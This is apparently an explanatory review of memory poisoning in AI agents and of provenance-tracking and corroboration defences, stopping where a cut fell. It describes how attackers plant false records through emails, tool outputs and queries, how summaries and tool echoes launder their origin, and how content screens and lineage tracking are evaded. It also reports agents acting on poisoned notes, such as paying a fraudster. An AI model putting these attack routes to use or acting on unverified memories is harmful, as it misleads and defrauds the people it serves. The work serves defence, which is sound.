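# Provenance and Corroboration Requirements as a Defence Against Memory Poisoning in AI Agents

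## How an agent's memory is poisoned and why reading the text is not enough

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model reads messages and documents and uses software tools to take actions, such as sending emails, editing files and scheduling payments. Many agents now have a long-term memory, a store of notes kept after a conversation ends so that users don't have to repeat their preferences, contacts and procedures. Memory poisoning means getting false or malicious content into that store so that it affects later sessions. One proposed defence records where each note came from (its provenance) and lets the note influence an action only if enough independent sources, or the results of earlier actions, support it. Whether this defence is worthwhile depends on how the attack works and what simpler defences miss.

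Suppose an agent that handles a company's accounts receives an email, apparently from a supplier, saying that the supplier has changed banks and giving a new account number. The agent saves a note of the change. Three weeks later, an employee asks it to pay the supplier's invoice, and it sends the money to the new account. If the email came from a fraudster, the company has paid the fraudster. But suppliers do change banks, and a single email may be all the notice they give, so a fraudulent note can match an honest one word for word.

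### Write, retrieve, act

The agent in this example writes the note to the store, retrieves it when a later request seems to call for it, and then acts with the note in its context (the text given to the model). These three steps are enough to follow one false note, though *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) divides the same life cycle into six phases by adding storage, sharing between agents, and deletion.

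*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) describes the sequence formally. If M is the store and U is the input to a session, the store afterwards is M′ = M ∪ W(U, M), where W is whatever mechanism writes notes. In a later session with input U′, the agent's response is G(U′, R(U′, M′)), where R selects notes and G is the model that answers. The attacker needs W to store the false note, R to retrieve it and G to follow it. The chance of success is therefore the rate of storage, times the rate of retrieval among stored notes, times the rate of use among retrieved ones, and a defence can aim to lower any of these rates.

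Most of the attacker's effort goes into the write step. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, a systematic study of the subject, distinguish four channels by which notes reach the store:

- Explicit instruction: some text tells the agent to remember something, and the agent saves it as given.
- Standing policy: the system prompt (the developer's permanent instructions) tells the agent to save whatever seems relevant, and the model judges what qualifies.
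- Compaction: the context fills up or the session ends, and the agent saves a summary of what happened.
- Experience to procedure: the agent turns a task it has just completed into a routine for reuse.

The supplier's email would probably enter by standing policy. Nobody ordered the agent to save the account number; it looked useful.

Many parties can feed these channels. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) lists user input, tool outputs and messages from other agents. Tool outputs include every web page, document and email that the agent opens. All of this enters the same context as the user's own words, and Dash and colleagues argue that models cannot reliably tell who wrote which part. An outsider with no password or direct access to the memory store can still write to it by sending the agent something to read.

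In ordinary prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in a document and the agent obeys it during the session. Memory poisoning can also affect later sessions. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that falsely says the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to some address. An agent without memory may leak one invoice, but an agent with memory may store the instruction as a preference and forward every invoice from then on, long after the email has left its context.

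Yang and colleagues also measured how often each of the three steps succeeded. They planted one poisoned tool result in each of 93 sequences of office, travel, banking and chat tasks, using five open-source memory systems. With payloads they had not tuned, four of the five systems stored some version of the poison in about 98% of runs or more. Retrieval varied far more, from 33% to 90% of later tasks, and the agents carried out the attacker's aim in only 8% to 21% of later tasks, so storage rates alone are a poor measure of harm. In one banking run, the system stored the poison word for word, but the search returned extracted facts that left it out.

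### The main families of attack

The simplest kind of attack is the planted record, in which the attacker puts a false statement into something the agent will read. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, tested essentially the supplier case, with an email address in place of a bank account. The attacker sends an email saying that a colleague's address has changed, the agent stores the new one, and the user's next message to that colleague goes to the attacker. Across 16 scenarios, five memory designs and four language models, the agents stored the payload about 98% of the time, and the average activation rate was about 60%. Before each attack the memory held a simulated working week, so the false note competed with other records, though not many. Torres and colleagues consider insiders as well as strangers, and an insider who knows names and projects can write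 an email with nothing in it to trigger a spam filter.

A second route does not require a document. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) introduced MINJA, an attack in which an ordinary user of a shared agent asks a series of harmless-looking questions that lead the agent to write the false record itself. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack on a health records agent, using a false record stating that one patient's data is now stored under another patient's number. With an empty memory, the attack worked 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 53% on a small Llama model. When the memory already held six genuine records, two of them about the same patient, the success rates fell to 6.67% and 0%.

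This large drop is good news for a company whose agent already holds years of notes on its suppliers, but the result comes from one pair of patients, one question and fifty wordings of the attack, with a retrieval method that compares strings letter by letter. Yang and colleagues found the same tendency on a larger scale. After about fifty sessions of harmless history, the poison took effect in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and in one system it never did. In the worst-affected system, though, 45% of runs still contained at least one successful attack, and one is enough to divert a payment.

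Dormant records have no effect until the agent retrieves them for a relevant request. Pulipaka and colleagues used documents to plant false facts about the user in memory, then started new conversations. On tasks that required the agent to act, their retrieval system returned the false memory for 94–98% of requests on a related topic and 13–18% of unrelated ones. When it was retrieved for a related request, the agents followed it in 60–89% of cases. A false bank account for a supplier stays dormant without any special design, because it isn't retrieved until somebody pays that supplier. Gao and colleagues add a variant that splits the attack across several records, each harmless when read separately, that mislead the agent when it retrieves them together.

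Dash and colleagues built a benchmark, MPBench, to compare such attacks. It contains 3,240 attack cases in six classes and 2,997 harmless ones. In each case, the agent receives a task with the payload somewhere in the material. The benchmark then checks the agent's memory and opens a new session with a related request. The researchers ran it on two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both using the model GPT-OSS-120B.

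| Attack class | Stored: OpenClaw | Stored: HERMES | Followed later, if stored: OpenClaw | Followed later, if stored: HERMES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command to remember | 18% | 43% | 44% | 86% |
| Command that waits for the user to say "yes" | 68% | 76% | 14% | 93% |
| Repetition, so that a summary keeps the claim | 45% | 85% | 11% | 70% |
| False fact that fits the saving policy | 8% | 65% | 6% | 42% |
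| Fabricated record of a past success | 32% | 73% | 12% | 35% |
| Harmful step inside a saved routine | n/a | 58% | n/a | 62% |

The supplier's email belongs in the fourth row. Multiplying the two rates gives an end-to-end rate of about 27% on HERMES and about 0.5% on OpenClaw, a gap of more than fifty to one with the same language model. Dash and colleagues attribute the gap to design, since HERMES saves more freely and loads its memory into every new session, while OpenClaw saves less and retrieves memories only when the agent runs a search. Saving freely and loading memory automatically make an agent's memory more useful, but also expose it to poisoning. The exact rates should be read with some caution because, for email, web and chat, the benchmark gave the agent the payload in a labelled block, with a warning that the data was untrusted, instead of letting the agent fetch it.

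### Why a screen does not see a false statement

One defence is to read each candidate note before saving it and refuse the malicious ones. This can work well against payloads that contain instructions. The best document scanner that Pulipaka and colleagues tried located the planted text with a score above 0.96. Detection gets worse as the instructions become less explicit. Dash and colleagues ran four prompt-injection detectors on MPBench, and the strongest caught 84% of payloads with explicit markers but only 43% of those written as ordinary facts, precedents or procedures. Adapting that detector to memory poisoning did not help.

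*Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) tested an attack in which the planted text contained no instructions. The target was Aegis, an open-source memory layer from Karunanidhi's own company. It was loaded with chat histories from LongMemEval, a benchmark that places the evidence for each question among roughly fifty sessions of conversation. For each of 120 questions, a language model received the question and its true answer, made up a plausible wrong answer, and wrote three short exchanges stating it in everyday language. In one case, the user has 20 Spotify playlists and the planted exchange gives the number as 15. The 360 false records made up about 1.2% of the stored text. Accuracy fell from 0.850 (102 correct answers) to 0.300 (36). For every question, a false record ranked first in the search results.

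Before saving a record, Aegis screens it in four stages: format checks, a search for passwords and personal data, rules for known injection phrasing, and a language-model classifier. The full screen caught 83% of a separate set of 250 indirect injections (instructions that reach the agent through tool output), but it refused none of the 360 false statements.

The 83% somewhat overstates how well the screen detects injections. Of the roughly 208 it caught, the search for passwords alone accounts for 155, because those attacks happened to contain strings that look like credentials. But if Karunanidhi's explanation is right, even a better injection detector would have caught none of the false statements. Instructions aimed at the model have a recognisable form, while nothing in the text of a false statement shows that it is false. To reject "15 playlists", the screen would need access to the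 correct number, 20, and a system with that access would not need the memory.

The measurement covers one system, with one search method and one model answering the questions. Karunanidhi argues that the screening result extends to other screens but does not claim to have tested them. The attacker also did not rewrite the false records after seeing how the screen or the search handled them, so the attack could be stronger than the results suggest. Karunanidhi calls this the weakest attack of its kind, which slightly understates its strength, because the generator knew each question in advance and reused its key words. A fraudster has that advantage too, since anyone can guess that an accounts agent will one day look up where to pay a supplier.

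A screen can catch some poisoned notes without verifying whether they are true. It can check the topic. MPBench's fact-like payloads include a claim that staff should re-enter their passwords on an outside website, which a reader with no inside knowledge would find suspicious. This may be why detectors caught some of these payloads and none of the playlists. A screen can also check how closely a note resembles users' queries. *MEMSAD* (2026) describes a detector that compares each candidate note with recent queries and rejects notes that resemble them far more closely than normal ones do. A detector of this type might well have flagged some of Karunanidhi's false records, since they borrowed their wording from the questions. Finally, a screen can check a new note against older ones. Gao and colleagues found that such consistency checks substantially suppress attacks that rely on a single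 openly harmful record, but not split or dormant ones.

None of this settles the supplier case. Every notice of a new bank account, honest or fraudulent, touches a sensitive topic, resembles the question an employee will later ask, and contradicts the account already on file. A screen strict enough to block the fraudulent notice would also block the real one. Telling them apart requires knowing who sent the email and whether the supplier confirms the change by another route, and the note itself can't establish either.

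### Two measures

Judging a defence against this kind of attack takes two numbers. Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts in which the attacker's intended result occurs; here, the share of forged notices that end in a payment to the forger. Recall is the share of true and useful memories that a defence still lets the agent use. (In work on detectors "recall" usually means the share of attacks caught, a different quantity.)

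Published attack success rates need careful reading because researchers count different events as successes. Dash and colleagues count an attack as successful when the malicious content reaches the memory store, so their 67% average for HERMES measures how often that content was stored. Yang and colleagues count only successes in the session when the agent first reads the malicious content, and report later effects separately.

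Even a well-defined attack success rate is misleading on its own. Karunanidhi, who later tested whether ranking memories by provenance could succeed where the screen failed, objects that the rate does not distinguish a memory that resisted an attack from one that the attack ruined. If false records crowd the true ones out of the search results, the agent may have no answer, and the attack counts as a failure because the attacker's intended answer never appears. The rate also doesn't measure the harm a defence does when nobody attacks. Suppose the accounts agent receives twenty notices of changed bank details in a year, nineteen honest and one forged, and ignores them all. Its attack success rate is zero, but it sends nineteen suppliers' payments to their old accounts.

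## Provenance: what a record of origin proves and how it is lost

A note's text can't show who sent it, so a defence has to record the sender separately, in a provenance record that also lists whatever else went into the note. For the note about the supplier's bank account, a full record would include the mailbox and the outside address, the date, the session in which the agent wrote the note, and any older notes in the agent's context at the time.

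Most designs reduce this record to an origin label, the trust class that a memory receives when the agent writes it. The label depends only on the channel through which the content arrived. The user's words get a high-trust label, while web pages and outside emails get a low-trust one. An email that opens with "This is your finance director" still gets the low-trust label if it came from outside.

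### Origin, truth and authority

A high or low label is often a poor guide to whether a note is true. In the earlier example of twenty notices of changed bank details, all twenty have the same low label, although nineteen are true. If a fraudster phones an employee with a new account number and the employee types it into the agent, the false note gets the user's high label.

A complete history of an action doesn't prove that the claims behind it are true. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of provenance in agents, distinguishes what influenced an action from what supports a claim, and points out that a false memory can cause an action without supporting any claim. For example, a log may show that an agent made a payment because of a note saying a supplier had changed banks, and that the note came from an email. This explains the payment, but it isn't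 evidence that the supplier changed banks.

A label can settle a memory's authority, meaning what the memory is allowed to cause. A company can decide in advance that outside emails may inform an answer but may not redirect a payment, and software can enforce this without knowing whether any given email is honest. The software does this at an action gate, which checks just before the agent acts whether the memories behind the action carry enough authority. Gates matter most for consequential actions, which have effects outside the conversation, such as making payments, changing settings and sending data out.

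### How a summary or a tool loses the source

When the supplier's email arrives, the agent could save "On 3 March an email from an outside address gave the supplier's new account as X". But agents compress what they save, so it is more likely to save "The supplier uses account X". The shorter note leaves out where the account number came from, which is the one fact that would make a careful person pause before paying. Three weeks later, the note looks just like one copied from the company's own ledger.

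Laundering is any step that makes content from an untrusted source appear to come from a trusted one. The attacker doesn't have to do anything clever, because ordinary summarising is enough.

Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, measured how often agents' notes misrepresent the origin of outside content. They had six small open models condense agent sessions into notes, using a prompt that asked for helpful memories but did not mention tracking sources. They built 96 attack cases from AgentDojo, a public benchmark of banking, travel and office tasks. Depending on the model, 96–100% of the notes presented outside content as the user's history, an established workflow or a confirmation. The notes led to the attacker's action far less often, in 5–49% of cases, so the attack success rate can be low even when almost all source information is lost.

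A usable label has to sit in a separate field that the model cannot write to, not in the text of the note. Xu and colleagues had the model mention the source in the note, without adding a gate. On 30 synthetic attack cases, the attacks succeeded 97% of the time with notes from one model and 100% with notes from another, which was no improvement on ordinary notes. They also scanned the ordinary notes for signs of outside origin, but this stopped no attacks because the signs were already gone. An attacker can also write "confirmed by the user" into an email.

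The software around the model can also lose the record of who wrote a message. In *Compaction Laundering*, Dabirsiaghi (2026) tested whether a forged approval would enter a coding agent's summary of the conversation as the user's own words. It did in 87–100% of tests on five agents that turn the conversation into plain text before summarising it, but in no tests on four agents that keep each message's sender in a separate field.

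Provenance can also be lost when information passes through a tool. Suppose the agent passes the supplier's email to the company's invoice reader, which extracts the account number and returns it. A system that checks only the last step will label the number as trusted because it came from an approved internal tool, even though the tool only copied it from the email. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, calls this a trusted-tool echo.

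### A firewall based on the least trusted source

Xu and colleagues' own defence, the Provenance-Preserving Memory Firewall, works at three moments. When the agent saves a note, the language model writes only the text. The platform (the ordinary software around the model) fills in the source, the trust level, the history of rewriting and a flag for outside content. The trust levels run from lowest to highest:

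Unknown < External < Trusted tool < User history < User-confirmed < System

A note can mix material from several places, so the firewall assigns authority to each claim separately. For a claim q in a memory m, the rule is

auth(q, m) ≤ min { auth(oᵢ) : oᵢ ∈ supp(q) }

where supp(q) is the set of observations that support the claim and auth is the trust level. In words, a claim has no more authority than its least trusted supporting source. If a note combines the ledger's address for the supplier with the email's account number, the address keeps the ledger's level and the account number is External.

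Under this formula, a second source can lower a claim's authority but never raise it. If the ledger and the email both gave account X, the claim would still count as External. Its authority rises only if the platform itself records a confirmation tied to a particular user, target, type of action and scope.

When the agent proposes an action, the firewall identifies which memories supplied the action's details. It uses the memory identifiers if the agent cites them, and otherwise matches account numbers, addresses and file names against the stored records. If a match is partial or ambiguous, it uses the lowest trust level among all the retrieved memories. This step uses no language model. The gate then compares the resulting trust level with the level the action requires.

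| Risk class | Examples | Lowest level that can authorise it |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Searching, opening a page | External |
| Navigation | Opening a saved workflow | User history |
| Effect | Sending an email, deleting a file | User-confirmed |
| Purchase | Payment, booking | User-confirmed |
| Credential | Changing a password | User-confirmed |

Paying the supplier is a purchase and account X has trust level External, so the gate blocks the payment. If an employee confirms a payment to account X, the platform records the confirmation and the payment can go through. The invoice reader doesn't help the fraudster, because a trusted tool's output takes the lowest trust level among its inputs.

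Xu and colleagues compared the firewall with several filters. In the results below, a 14-billion-parameter model wrote the notes for the first two settings. In the web sandbox, an attack counted only if it changed something on a real local server. Each cell gives the share of attacks that succeeded, then the share of legitimate actions the agent completed.

| Setting (attacks / legitimate cases) | No defence | Content filter | Firewall |
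|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic cases (30 / 12) | 93% / 100% | 20% / 50% | 0% / 100% |
| AgentDojo cases (96 / 24) | 49% / 4% | 28% / 0% | 0% / 100% |
| Web sandbox (20 / 5) | 100% / 100% | 30% / 0% | 0% / 100% |

The largest set of attacks taken from recorded agent runs contained 629, and none succeeded. The true success rate for attacks of that kind is therefore below about 0.5%, with 95% confidence.

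These perfect scores show that the firewall follows its rule, but they give little evidence of how well the rule suits ordinary work, where a supplier's honest email arrives without a confirmation. Every legitimate case came with a recorded user confirmation, and no attack case did. The gate lets a high-risk action through only if it finds such a record, so it was bound to separate the two groups as long as the software worked and the labels were right. The closest test to ordinary work used 50 legitimate actions that lacked support. The gate refused all 50 at first and allowed each one after a single confirmation.

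In the AgentDojo row, the share of completed legitimate actions rises from 4% to 100%. The gate cannot have caused this gain, because a gate can only refuse actions. The gain presumably comes from the structured records that the firewall used in place of ordinary notes, so the row compares two ways of writing memories as well as two ways of guarding them.

The more useful results concern bad metadata. Xu and colleagues damaged the labels on 726 recorded runs, of which 629 were attacks and 97 were legitimate:

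- With the source missing from 10% of records, no attack succeeded, but the completion of legitimate actions fell to 89%.
- With the source missing from 20%, no attack succeeded and completion fell to 81%.
- With 20% of confirmations missing, no attack succeeded and completion fell to 78%.
- With 10% of confirmations forged, 8.8% of attacks succeeded.
- With 10% of actions wrongly marked as read-only, 11.2% of attacks succeeded.

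Missing labels make the agent less useful, because the firewall treats an unknown source as untrusted. Wrong labels let attacks through at roughly the rate of mislabelling. However, no attack succeeded when Xu and colleagues mislabelled 10% of outside sources as "user history", because the high-risk actions required a confirmation as well as a good source.

A valid label helps only if it reaches the firewall. When Xu and colleagues added twenty distracting notes to each run and let the agent retrieve only ten, the search missed the confirmation in about a fifth of legitimate cases, and the firewall blocked those actions. Retrieving twenty notes reduced these failures to 1%.

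### Tracing descent with MemLineage

The firewall must identify which observations support a claim. This is simple for a note about one email, but harder when the agent bases notes on older notes that summarise other material. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) addresses this by recording which earlier memories each memory was derived from.

Each writer, whether the user, the agent or a tool, signs its notes with a cryptographic key, and the system enters each note in a log that nobody can edit undetected. A signature shows who wrote a note and that nobody has altered it since, but not what the writer relied on. If the agent writes a note based on the fraudster's email, the note still carries the agent's valid signature.

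For this reason the system also records parents. When the agent writes a note c, every memory or tool output then in its context is a candidate parent p, and each gets a weight w(p, c) between 0 and 1 for how much it influenced the note. Trust levels are numbers from 0 (trusted) to 3 (external), so a higher number is worse. The new note's level is

trust(c) = max over p of 1[w(p, c) > t] · trust(p)

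where t is a threshold and 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A note therefore inherits the worst level among the parents whose weight exceeds the threshold. Ouyang and Hou prove that if every link in a chain exceeds the threshold, an untrusted label at the start reaches the end, however many summaries lie between. The proof goes link by link: each strong link passes the label to the next note.

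Setting the weights is the hard part. The simplest method, which Ouyang and Hou call "coarse", gives a weight of 1 to everything in the context. It can't lose a parent that was in the context, but it also marks notes as untrusted just because an unrelated web page was open at the time. A language model can estimate influence more finely, but it may miss real links. Ouyang and Hou simulated a judge that gives the first link a weight of 0.9 and multiplies the weight by 0.7 at each further rewrite. The fifth link has a weight of 0.9 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.22, so with a threshold of 0.3 the untrusted label disappears at the fifth step.

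When no parent exceeds the threshold, MemLineage labels the note as trusted by default, so a note whose source has been lost is treated like one from a trusted source. Ouyang and Hou confirmed that attacks succeed if the agent fails to declare a parent or if the untrusted parent's weight falls below the threshold. They offer a strict mode that refuses sensitive actions based on notes without parents. This stops the first kind of attack, but in their tests it also refused to send an email on an instruction that the user had saved directly, because such an instruction has no parents either.

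With coarse weights, the system stopped all three scripted attacks. Signatures alone stopped only the attack in which an unregistered writer planted the note, and failed in the two where the poisoned note carried an accepted signature. The tests used no language model and each followed one fixed script, so the results are passes and failures, not success rates.

A small test with live models came closer to the supplier case. An outside document was summarised in one session, and the agent retrieved only the summary in the next. Without a defence, the model GPT-5.3-Codex attempted the forbidden action in 5 of 20 runs and carried it out each time. With MemLineage, it never carried out the action in 20 runs, though that result is compatible with a true rate of up to 16%.

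Ouyang and Hou also show why it helps to trace each detail of an action separately. They tested 13 scripted actions in which trusted and untrusted material shared the same context. A gate that refused whenever untrusted material was present completed none of them. A second gate checked the source of each detail and replaced an attacker's value when a trusted source supplied another. It completed nine and let none of the attacker's values through. In the supplier example, the second gate would pay the account in the ledger, which is correct only if the notice is forged.

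### Fixing origin when the memory is written

Louck's design, TMA-NM (Tamper-evident Memory Authority, Non-Malleable), addresses the risk that an attacker can weaken or break the link between a memory and the content it came from. It assigns each memory's authority based on its origin when the memory is written, and never recalculates it. Content from an untrusted outside source cannot justify any consequential action. The agent's own notes can inform its answers, and content from the user or a trusted tool can justify actions.

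Everything that the agent derives from a memory inherits that memory's restrictions. For example, the agent wrote the note "The supplier uses account X" itself, but the information came from an outside email, so the note has only the email's authority. If the agent passes any untrusted data to a tool, such as an invoice reader, the system treats the output as untrusted too, without inspecting how the tool works. An untrusted value can justify a payment only if two independent trusted parties support it or the user authorises that specific payment.

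In practice, TMA-NM is close to MemLineage with coarse weights, since both pass the worst label on to every descendant. The main differences are that TMA-NM has no threshold for a link to fall below and no default that treats an unknown source as trusted.

Louck uses the word "malleable" for defences whose labels an attacker can improve. Let D be a defence that gives each memory x a level in the order untrusted < agent < trusted. The attacker can have the agent summarise x, have a trusted tool repeat it, or plant several untrusted items that agree with it. D is malleable if, for some memory x and some sequence s of these moves,

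D(s(x)) > D(x)

without any trusted party or user having agreed to the change. If the outside email counts as untrusted but its summary counts as the agent's own knowledge, the defence is malleable.

Two theorems follow from this definition. First, any gate that bases its decision on a memory's content, or on a link of descent that depends on the content, is malleable and can be led to allow a forbidden action. For example, the agent stores an untrusted item, paraphrases it and acts on the paraphrase. Second, a forbidden action is also possible if origin is not bound when a memory is written, so the binding is necessary within the model.

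Louck checked both results with TLC, a program that explores every state a formally described system can reach. The model had three memory slots and at most two sessions, and it required two trusted supporters to raise an item's authority. The small size isn't a serious problem here, because a failure that occurs with three memories can also occur with three thousand. The modelling choices matter more. In Louck's model, paraphrasing can erase the link between a note and its source. In MemLineage's coarse mode, the link depends on what was in the context, not on the note's wording, so a paraphrase leaves it in place. The first theorem is therefore a good argument against inferring descent from text, but a weaker one against recording it as it happens.

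### The benchmark over eight models

Louck then compared five kinds of defence on eight language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba. He tested each model against a direct attack and the three kinds of laundering, with 24 runs of each. The "capability tracking" defence follows the flow of data within a session but treats stored memories as clean.

| Defence | Direct attacks that succeeded | Laundered attacks that succeeded | Supported legitimate actions allowed | Unsupported legitimate actions allowed without asking |
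|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Content scoring | 0% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Lineage tracking | 0% | 47% | 100% | 0% |
| Capability tracking | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The last column describes the honest supplier. Under TMA-NM, a true notice from a single outside email never leads to an automatic payment. Louck regards this as correct behaviour, since the user can let the payment proceed by confirming it once. The 100% in the previous column covers only actions that already had the required support.

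The laundering figures mostly measure the models rather than how well each defence resists. Without a defence, laundering succeeded in 74% of runs by summary, 68% by tool echo and 61% by planted agreement, an average of 68%. With content scoring the average was still 68%, so it stopped nothing. Lineage tracking stopped planted agreement completely and the other two not at all, which gives an average of about 47% ((74 + 68 + 0) / 3). Each defence either blocked a route completely or left it fully open, depending on the decision rule that Louck wrote for it.

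Louck built all the baselines and describes each as the strongest faithful version of its kind, but the content scorer's rule was lenient. It allowed an action if any supporting memory looked harmless or if two memories agreed. Louck also tested using a language model to score each memory for malice, with three models, 81 laundered attacks and 27 legitimate actions. At the best setting that still allowed every legitimate action, 26% of attacks succeeded, compared with 68% in the main table. Getting below 5% meant refusing two-thirds of the legitimate actions. Content scoring therefore does fall short, but by less than the main table suggests.

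In Louck's lineage baseline, a summary always loses the link to its source, and the baseline then treats that source as trusted. MemLineage also trusts a source by default when the link is lost, but Ouyang and Hou's main configuration kept the untrusted label through a summary. Louck did not run MemLineage's own software, so the 47% is best read as the result for a lineage system that has lost track of its sources.

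Louck tested a stricter version that refuses to act when the source is unclear. On three models, this cut successful laundering by summary from 78% to 0%, but tool echoes still succeeded 74% of the time. The stricter rule doesn't stop tool echoes because their source seems clear. The account number came from the invoice reader, which is on the trusted list, so the link is treated as definite and trusted. The stricter version also refused every legitimate action whose source was unclear, all of which the lenient version had allowed.

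Stopping the echo requires checking the tool's inputs. TMA-NM and Xu and colleagues' firewall both do this, and a lineage system could too. Louck accepts this but would count such a system as a form of TMA-NM. The result therefore reflects one missing rule more than a limit of lineage tracking in general.

Two further tests went beyond Louck's own scenarios. Louck rebuilt versions of four published attacks for the benchmark, and they succeeded in 38% of attempts without a defence, 20% against lineage tracking and none of 1,152 against TMA-NM. Louck also attached TMA-NM to Mem0, a widely available memory product that rewrites notes as it stores them. Attacks succeeded in half of 96 runs without TMA-NM and in none with it. The labels survived the rewriting because TMA-NM stores them separately from the text that Mem0 edits.

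All of these zeros depend on Louck's stated assumption that every memory gets the right label when the agent writes it. If an attacker takes over a trusted tool, the tool's false output counts as trusted, and so does everything the agent later derives from it. Binding labels permanently protects wrong labels as well as right ones. Louck's benchmark assigns the labels correctly by design, so it can't measure how often a real company's systems would get them wrong. Xu and colleagues' forged confirmations show how much harm such errors could do, but they chose the 10% error rate rather than estimating it from practice.

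Correct labels aren't sufficient either, because the gate must also know which memory an action relies on. In a supporting study across the same eight models, Louck's system identified that memory by matching text, which an attacker could evade by disguising the value. An agent might also piece together an account number from fragments in several notes, none of which contains the whole number. Louck proposes attaching an unforgeable token to each value and carrying it through every step, but leaves that to future work.

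## Corroboration: what counts as a second source

An origin label limits what actions a note may trigger, but an honest supplier's email and a fraudster's get the same label. To pay only the supplier, the agent needs evidence from another source. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026), a study of how language models use stored notes, also concludes that no single memory should be enough to decide an action. The models in the study followed confidently worded notes regardless of the source the notes gave.

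Under a corroboration requirement, a memory may influence an action only if at least k independent trusted sources support it, where the operator chooses k. A source supports a memory if it makes the same claim. To support a memory that the supplier's account number is X, a source must give that same number. A letter stating only that the supplier has changed banks doesn't support it.

### When two sources are independent

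Two sources are independent if neither copies the other, they share no upstream source, and no single party controls both. If any of these conditions fails, one mistake or lie can appear in both sources and look like agreement.

He and Yu (2026), in *Stored Is Not Supported*, turn the conditions on copying and shared sources into a test on the record of descent. They draw each memory as a point in a graph, with arrows leading to it from whatever it was derived from. Points with no arrows leading in are roots, such as a signed message or an imported document. If R(u) is the set of roots behind memory u that the system's policy accepts, then u and v are independent when

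R(u) ≠ ∅, R(v) ≠ ∅ and R(u) ∩ R(v) = ∅

Two memories corroborate each other if each has at least one accepted root and they have no accepted root in common. Ten paraphrases of the supplier's email lead back to one root, so they count as one source. A note whose origin is lost has no accepted root and can't corroborate anything, whereas MemLineage would treat it as trusted by default.

The test depends on what the graph records. If a fraudster sends two emails from different addresses, the emails have separate roots, because the arrows show what each item was derived from, not who controls it. He and Yu acknowledge that authenticating a source doesn't establish its independence. Their software passes 24 hand-written test cases but doesn't yet trace a full graph, so the definition is closer to a specification than a tested defence.

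Several common kinds of agreement fail at least one of the conditions:

| Apparent agreement | Link between the sources | Sources to count | Where the link would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two news sites quote one press release | Shared upstream source | 1 | In the articles, if they credit the release |
| Two services of one vendor return the same account | Same controller | 1 | In a register of who runs each service |
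| A trusted tool reports what it read on a web page the agent has also read | Shared upstream source | 1 | In the tool's logged inputs |
| The user repeats what the agent told them | Copying | 1 | In the conversation log |
| An employee confirms the account by phoning the number in the email | Same controller | 1 | In the origin of the phone number |
| An employee confirms it by phoning a number already on file | None known | 2 | n/a |

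Cases where a user repeats the agent's words are particularly hard to handle. Suppose the agent tells an employee that the supplier has moved to account X, and she later types "pay them at account X". Her message gets the user's high-trust label, although the account number came from the email. She is entitled to order the payment, so her message can authorise it, but it adds no evidence that the account belongs to the supplier.

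### How much a second source adds

Suppose a source asserts a claim with probability 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.1 if it is false. By Bayes' rule, one assertion multiplies the odds on the claim (the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false) by 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. Two such sources, if independent, multiply the odds by 9 × 9 = 81. If the second source copies the first, it would have agreed whether or not the claim was true, so the factor stays at 9. A claim that starts at even odds therefore has a 98.8% chance of being true if the two sources are independent, and a 90% chance if the second is a copy.

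Many sources copy only some of their content. If the second source copies the first with probability c and otherwise judges for itself, its agreement multiplies the odds by

(c + (1 − c) × 0.9) / (c + (1 − c) × 0.1)

The second source's factor is 9 when the chance of copying, c, is 0, about 4.8 when c = 0.1 and about 1.2 when c = 0.8. A one-in-ten chance of copying therefore cuts the factor by nearly half.

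An attacker who controls every source is a bigger problem. Suppose that whenever the claim is false, there is a probability q that one attacker controls all the sources and makes them assert it. If k sources agree, the odds are multiplied by

0.9ᵏ / (q + (1 − q) × 0.1ᵏ)

The numerator is the chance that k honest sources all assert a true claim. The denominator adds the chance that all k sources assert a false one, either because the attacker controls them or because they all err without his interference. The table below uses q = 0.02 and compares this case with two others.

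| Agreeing sources (k) | No attacker | One attacker may control all sources (2%) | Attacker must take over each source separately (2% each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| 2 | 81 | 27 | 58 |
| 3 | 729 | 35 | 444 |
| 4 | 6,561 | 33 | 3,384 |

With common control, the factor cannot exceed 1/q, here 50, because the numerator is at most 1 and the denominator is at least q. The factor falls slightly from three sources to four because four honest sources all assert a true claim only 66% of the time, while the attacker's sources always agree. Unanimous agreement therefore starts to become slight evidence of an attacker.

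Past a certain point, more agreement adds nothing, and only a lower q helps. Lowering q from 0.02 to 0.002 raises the factor for three sources from 35 to 243, which no number of extra sources could achieve at the original q. The last column of the table shows why separate control matters. If the attacker has to take over each source separately, with an independent 2% chance each time, each added source makes him less likely to control them all.

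The calculation assumes that the sources are equally reliable, that honest ones err independently, and that the attacker controls all of them or none. It also assumes that every source consulted agrees, so it doesn't cover a search that finds two sources supporting a claim and ignores three that contradict it. The 2% is only an illustration. For bank details the true figure could be much higher, because a false notice of a new account is rarely an innocent mistake, and whoever sends it has a reason to forge the confirmation too.

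The value 0.1 also overstates the danger of honest errors for an account number. Two careless clerks may both get a number wrong, but hardly ever in the same way. When two sources agree on a false account number, they almost certainly have a common origin or a common controller.

### Finding copies by their shared errors

Data researchers used the same observation to detect copying long before agents had memories. Web sources often copy one another without saying so. In *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues give examples of false information that spread across many sources, including a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a report of a second United Airlines bankruptcy.

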